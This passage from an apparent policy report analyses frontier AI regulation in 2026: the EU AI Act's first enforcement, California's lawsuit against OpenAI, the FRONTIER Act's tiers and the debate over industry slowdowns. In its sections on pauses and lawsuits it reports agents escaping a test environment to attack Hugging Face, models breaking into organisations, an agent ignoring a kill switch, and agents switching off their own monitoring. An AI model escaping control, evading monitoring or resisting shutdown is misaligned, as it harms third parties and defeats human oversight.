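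The condition about a lead suggests that competition was the main cause of the change, although it came less than two months after SB 53 took effect and the law gives companies a reason to promise less. This fits the racing model described earlier, in which a team that slows down alone halves its own payoff. No law required Anthropic to keep the pledge, and the company was evidently willing to accept the damage to its reputation. The episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when it became burdensome.

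### The Commission's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions concerned security, testing by outsiders and the monitoring of models already on sale. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

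The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The summaries had been required for a year, though models already on the market in August 2025 had until 2027. During that year regulators could not fine anyone, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, found the regulators very cooperative. The companies seem to have behaved like the websites that resumed adding vendors when no GDPR fines came. The Commission could now measure deterrence by counting how many of these companies publish a summary.

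Virkkunen said in November that all the leading developers had answered the safety questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said that her officials had learned of some cases from the press and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Developers can report only what they have noticed, so a regulator that relies on their reports will miss the worst failures of monitoring.

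The Act may not apply to these incidents, because they happened during tests, before the models went on sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, and worry that this leaves a gap. If a court agreed with them, a developer could expect no fine for such an incident, regardless of the maximum the Act allows.

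In November, Virkkunen still described opening an investigation as a possible later step, so enforcement had not gone beyond requests for information. News reports had already called the Commission's questions an investigation, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did in mid-October. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil-society groups urge the EU to go on to its own evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

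The Commission has started to prepare for such checks by building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The same article reports that the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, and that in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, which is a reason to take the Commission's threats seriously. But Google had fought over these rules for years, and enforcement that slow may come too late for frontier models, which can become obsolete in months.

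### Pauses after accidents

The most visible changes in conduct in 2026 followed an accident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

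OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* links that pause to an agent that got past several safeguards and did not respond when staff activated a "kill switch".

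The order of events helps to separate the possible causes:

| Date in 2026 | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses its own incidents | |
| 2 August | | EU enforcement powers begin |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its pause | |
| Late August | Anthropic announces its pause | EU sends its first requests for information |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | California subpoenas OpenAI; White House accord |
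| November | | EU asks about the incidents; California sues OpenAI |

The attack is a far more likely cause of OpenAI's first pause than the EU's new powers, although a simple before-and-after comparison could credit the powers because the pause came 16 days after they took effect. OpenAI stopped before the EU had sent anyone a formal request. It had good reason to stop without one, because it had just learned that its test environment did not work, and another escape could have damaged its own systems as well as other people's.

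The laws may still have had some influence. Executives who expect an investigation have an extra reason to show restraint before it begins, and this may have lengthened the pauses. Customers may have mattered too, because a business that lets an agent into its computers wants to know that the agent will do only what it is allowed to do. Both possibilities are hard to test without the companies' internal records.

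Anthropic paused some of its training in August, six months after it dropped its pledge to pause. The two decisions are compatible because the old pledge could have stopped Anthropic's development indefinitely while its rivals continued, whereas the August pause covered part of its training and lasted weeks. OpenAI had also just announced a pause, so Anthropic was not slowing down alone. Competition seems to limit how much a developer will give up voluntarily, and a short, partial pause falls within that limit. Because the lead in capability changes hands so often, a developer that paused for much longer could lose its position.

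In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that American developers slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not agree. He said that unsafe laboratories should shut down and that developers face "incredible liabilities" if their models do damage.

### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November, soon after Huang's prediction about liability, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of "80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

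The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to all kinds of business. These laws may also threaten OpenAI more than SB 53 does. The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it surrender any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those profits could far exceed $1 million. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children.

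These cases came too late to have caused the August and September pauses, although fear of them might have contributed. They also make the effects of SB 53 and the AI Act harder to study. If OpenAI tightens its testing in 2027, researchers will have to work out whether it was responding to the new laws, the old ones or the accident.

Lawsuits can also discourage openness. In the weeks before the suit, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents could switch off their own monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both disclosures. Other developers may conclude, like the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model, that they should reveal no more than they must. But the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had not answered detailed questions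 from Bonta's office. Secrecy is therefore also legally risky, at least once an accident has become public.

### The White House accord and earlier promises

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a "statement of principles" under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". The accord has no legal penalties.

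All five frontier developers accepted the accord, including Meta, which had refused the EU's code. They had less to lose by signing the accord than the code, since a company can more easily claim to have robust controls than to have followed the code's detailed safety chapter. The president also opposes slowing AI down, so refusing him carried a political risk that refusing the EU did not. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they will change what they do.

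Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their systems and protecting model parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies in detail on these commitments, using the public record. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

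A low score in that study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing how. Companies have reason to keep security measures private, so the 17% score for security probably understates what they did. The scores also can't show which actions companies took because of the commitments.

Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their data to the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when no law required most of these disclosures. By the end of 2025, a few months after the EU's duties began, it had fallen to about 40. Some of the fall may be due to the researchers changing many of the questions and the set of companies. Even so, the index gives no sign that the AI Act quickly made developers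 more open.

Researchers could use such an index to test the laws more fairly. Some of its questions cover disclosures that the EU now requires, such as a summary of training data, and others cover disclosures that no law requires. If the same companies' answers to the first kind improve more after August 2026 than their answers to the second, the law is a plausible reason. This difference-in-differences design doesn't need a group of unregulated developers. It could still mislead if companies made up for each new disclosure by revealing less about something else.

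### Effects nobody has measured

By early December 2026, the EU had been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models for only four months, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. No published study has measured whether any of these laws has changed how many companies enter the industry, how concentrated it is, or how much training moves abroad. There is also no reliable figure for what frontier developers spend on compliance.

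The OECD's count of language-model developers reached 47 in April 2026, eight months after duties under the EU AI Act began, so the Act didn't stop new companies from forming. The count doesn't show how many more might have formed without the Act. It also includes developers of every size, and most are too small for the laws' strictest duties.

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the same as in the earlier invented example, deserves its own study. Researchers could look for developers that keep their revenue just below it or sell themselves to a larger company. They may find very few, because a company that can afford to train a model large enough to fall under the law will usually pass $500 million quickly or run out of money.

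Better data may arrive sooner on developers' conduct than on competition. From 2027, California's emergency-services office is due to publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report. The summaries will combine the reports and omit names, so they may show whether incidents are becoming more common but not which developers are controlling them.

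## The dispute over who would gain from US federal rules

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law aimed at frontier developers, so predictions about who would gain from one rest on the texts of bills and on what the people arguing about them stand to win or lose. This is weaker evidence than market shares or court records, because bills change before they pass and firms respond to laws in unexpected ways. But a bill's text can at least show who would have to pay, who would be exempt and who could stop a model's release.

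### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which relies on private auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

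Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

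Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Democrat Frank Pallone to chair the committee that has been handling the FRONTIER Act. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. If he vetoed a bill, the Democrats' 56 senators would need 11 Republicans to override him.

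Other proposals go further than the FRONTIER Act. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a developer could not release a model, even as open source, without complying. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, would permanently forbid the most capable systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors had not yet released the bill's full text.

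| | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Department of Energy | A new federal agency |
| What could stop a release | An emergency order | Failure to comply with the testing programme | The ban, or the pause |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million per day | Up to 20 years in prison |

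The prison term comes from OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the ones below it, and revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
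| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

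A large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. A very large developer's assessor, called an independent verification organisation in the bill, also judges whether the framework is good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment includes models the company uses only internally.

An assessor can't block a release, but it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. The bill sets no specific penalty for developers that reject an assessor's lesser recommendations, although Commerce's regulations might add one. Judged by who can stop a release, the bill creates an audit requirement with an emergency power of suspension rather than a licence. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House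 lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes another bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power.

The brake could cause a leading developer to lose most of its advantage before a judge considered the case. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, which is almost as long as the most capable model typically stays ahead, and no court can review it until Commerce issues a final order, except on constitutional grounds. But the bill would also make the brake the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for them to improvise measures like the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, unless they could argue that they were acting on other grounds.

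### The case for binding every leading firm

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out his argument in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, but wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

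His argument depends on the race described earlier, in which a developer that slows down alone mostly gives up its place. Events that autumn gave the argument some support. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's releases show that one firm's caution doesn't stop the others, though they don't show what Google would have done if Anthropic had delayed for longer.

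The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them:

- risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside each company
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor
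- safety standards that a company must meet before going further.

Anthropic is already trying out a 14-day wait of its own. It wants Congress to require a wait four to six times as long, which roughly indicates how much further Amodei thinks his company could go if its rivals had to do the same.

OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuseonx, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want one national law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's July text is meant to override. But the bill leaves general laws in place, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack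 relies on such laws, so the bill would not obviously protect OpenAI from that suit.

Casar responds to Amodei that slowing down isn't enough if nobody can control the result. A credible ban would also remove the prize companies are racing for, while merely slowing development would not. The ban would have to cover foreign developers too, and Sen. Bernie Sanders wants a worldwide one, according to a statement from his office.

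### The case that the leaders want protection

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the simplest reply in September when he said that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without a new law. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can do so. But if the two are not really a duopoly, Google could take the lead while they slow down.

Sacks also says that Anthropic is lobbying for a law that would apply from 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. In a post quoted by the Korean news site OhmyNews, he wrote that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". Anthropic's alleged draft is not public, so nobody outside the negotiations can check his claim. The figure has a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses systemic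 risk. But it is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and if Sacks is right, Anthropic wants a law that covers many more companies than Amodei's essays suggest.

Other critics fear a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, thinks incumbents that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and keep others out. He adds that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Anthropic's friends and funders dominate the field from which evaluators would come. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose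 their funding. Commerce has yet to write the regulations that would determine whether this rules out a non-profit that takes donations from Anthropic's employees.

It is hard to infer anyone's motives from their position in the race. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In December, OhmyNews found it suspicious that Amodei called for a slowdown when Google was catching up. A leader and a struggling rival can both want a slowdown for selfish reasons, so neither observation is strong evidence about Amodei's sincerity. His critics have interests too. A start-up founder, for example, benefits from lighter rules.

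The terms Anthropic asks for are more informative. A company that mainly wanted protection from rivals would probably seek a low threshold, a federal law that overrides state laws, and immunity from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, notes that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of state laws. He also wants companies that obey the rules to remain liable for damage they negligently cause, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Both positions would cost Anthropic money. But this evidence is not conclusive, because state laws and lawsuits also burden small companies, which are less able to afford them.

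A rule can be good even if the companies that support it do so out of self-interest. DuPont expected to profit from the limits on CFCs, which also protected the ozone layer. If a rule prevented $10 billion a year in expected damage, it would be worth having even if it let the leading developers earn an extra $1 billion at their customers' expense, though it would also be worth looking for a version that didn't give them that extra profit.

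### Who would pay

Developers would pay the auditors and assessors under the FRONTIER Act, and large ones would pay a fee to cover the cost of registration. Taking the invented figure of $20 million a year for audits and reports, the burden at the bottom of the two upper tiers would be:

| | Just large | Just very large |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual revenue | $17 million | $1.7 billion |
| Average annual development spending | $333 million | $3.3 billion |
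| $20 million as a share of revenue | 120% | 1.2% |
| $20 million as a share of development spending | 6% | 0.6% |

For Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $20 million is about 0.03%. The argument about fixed costs therefore applies best to a well-funded start-up with little to sell yet. Even for such a company, the table probably exaggerates the problem, because a yearly check on whether it follows its own framework should cost much less than continuous assessment. Investors who put up $333 million a year are also unlikely to withdraw over a bill of a few million.

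The exemptions do protect most entrants. A company that trains nothing above 10²⁶ operations has no duties, and Commerce can raise the thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors also widened the protection between drafts. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft required large developers to retain licensed assessors. The July bill requires this only of very large developers.

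The bill's effect on a start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model is less certain. The bill counts both the original training run and later modifications towards the 10²⁶ operations, so a court might decide that a small amount of extra training makes the start-up a frontier developer. The start-up would then have to publish a report and disclose incidents. It would not need an auditor, because that requirement depends on revenue and spending, so it would not face "the full weight of the regime" that Sacks warned about.

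A threshold that only rises weakens safety protections. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ in 16 months. Companies could then train equally dangerous models without being covered, and Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### Whether assessors would become a bottleneck

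The newsletter Amuseonx accepts that the FRONTIER Act exempts small companies, but its concern is a shortage of assessors. It argues that if only three firms qualified to inspect bridges and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would have the same effect as a ban.

The comparison is too strong when applied to the July text. A developer can release a model while its assessment is under way, so a backlog of assessments would not itself delay a release. Developers also do not have to retain an assessor until a year after the Commerce Department licenses one that can take a client.

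But the deadline for every developer to hire an assessor starts running as soon as one assessor is licensed. Suppose that a year later the licensed assessors can serve three clients and five developers need one. The two without an assessor could each face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That yearly maximum is about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 22% of the revenue of a company that has just entered the top tier. A court might well be lenient with a company that had tried to hire an assessor. The shortage would still be worst for the next company to enter the tier, because it would have only 90 days to find an assessor after its larger rivals had taken the available capacity.

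Commerce could reduce the risk by waiting until several assessors were ready before licensing the first. The bill also lets assessors subcontract specialised work and protects them from most lawsuits, which should attract more of them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, expects a competitive market of assessors who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. The protection from lawsuits weakens that claim, because a careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence. Developers would also choose and pay their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did. However, Commerce would receive each report at the same time as the developer and could order another assessment to check it.

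Government review before release would create a more serious queue. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits are not enough. If five developers each finished a model every three months, they would submit 20 a year, but a government that could review one a month would finish only 12. Developers would either release fewer models or wait longer each year, and whoever set the order of review would greatly influence which company led.

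### Whether a speed limit would freeze the ranking

A waiting period like Amodei's would change some companies' positions relative to others. Suppose the leader's models improve by 12 points a year on some test and a follower is six months, or 6 points, behind. If the rule slows both to 8 points a year, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap is only 4 points. If the rule exempts the follower and it keeps improving by 12 points a year, it closes the original 6-point gap in 18 months, though it may not if it depends on copying the leader.

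Who gains could depend on whether a rule covers sales as well as the developer's own use. If the leader must wait before using its new model itself but may sell it in the meantime, a rival might buy the model and use it in its own research while the leader can't. The rule would then help followers.

The leaders could profit if new models came out more slowly, even if their ranking didn't change. For example, a model that cost $3 billion to develop and earned $500 million a month would make $1 billion if a better one replaced it after eight months, or $125 million a month. If it were replaced after 12 months, it would make $3 billion, or $250 million a month. The slower pace would double the developer's monthly profit, while customers would wait longer for the better and cheaper models that competition has been giving them. This is the best argument of those who fear a cartel, but it holds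 only if followers can't offer a similar model in the meantime. So far, they have usually needed months to do so.

A waiting period set by a public agency is also less open to abuse than an antitrust exemption that lets rivals agree on a pace. Executives who meet to discuss safety could easily end up discussing release dates and prices, whereas a fixed waiting period gives them no reason to meet.

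If the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applied only to models more capable than today's best, trailing developers would catch up and prices would fall. If it also stopped the trailing developers, the current leaders would keep their advantage until the new agency opened, while spending much less on research.

### What would happen to open-weight models

The FRONTIER Act doesn't prohibit developers from publishing a model's parameters. If a developer has already released the model without them, publishing them can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. Otherwise the paperwork is the same as for a closed model.

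The emergency power affects open-weight and closed models less equally in practice. An order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who has already downloaded the model's weights and acts independently of the developer could keep using them. Commerce can stop a closed model at any time, so it has more reason to act before an open-weight release than before a closed one.

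A reviewer whose approval was required for release would have the same reason to be extra cautious. If reviews took equally long for open and closed models, the average lag of open-weight models would stay at four months. If reviewers took one month over closed models and four months over open ones, the lag would rise to seven months. American companies that release open-weight models would then lose customers to closed rivals, and perhaps to Chinese developers, whose models American users could download from abroad.

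The superintelligence ban could be hardest on open-weight developers. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes systems that "can easily" be modified to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A developer that publishes its model's parameters would have to predict what everyone else might do with them, while a closed developer controls who modifies its model.

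### Regulating companies instead of models

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers resemble an idea from Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the law should target large AI developers based on company characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than target models based on the computing used to train them.

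They argue that computing power is an increasingly poor guide to danger, partly because developers now improve models a great deal after the initial training, and also by letting them run longer on each question. Many risks also come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. If a developer has weak security, thieves could steal whichever model it is working on, and a model can do damage inside the company long before the company decides to sell it. A spending threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups, so they don't have to work out whether each new model is covered.

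One objection to a spending rule is that it would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little, such as a small company that matched DeepSeek's savings on training in a more dangerous field. The rule could also cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and poses none of the risks the law addresses. Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting up or by recording research as some other expense, which is why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together and defines AI spending regardless of how accountants treat it.

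Regulating a handful of named companies could also bring them closer to their regulator. Officials who deal with the same five firms every week may come to see the industry as those firms do, and the firms will offer some of them jobs. Customers might treat the assessor's reports as a sign of quality, which smaller developers would lack. But a rule that covered hundreds of companies would leave the regulator less time for each and burden many that pose little risk. Because so few companies can afford to develop the most capable AI models, the narrower rule seems better for frontier AI, provided it includes a way to cover an unusual small developer.

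The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by considering a company's size only if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. It leaves a gap because a company must have high revenue as well as high spending to move out of the lowest tier. A company that spent $15 billion on development and used its models only for its own research could have less than $50 million in revenue over three years. It would stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor or assessor, however capable its models were. Removing the revenue condition would close the gap, but it would also bring in start-ups that have raised a billion dollars and sold almost nothing.
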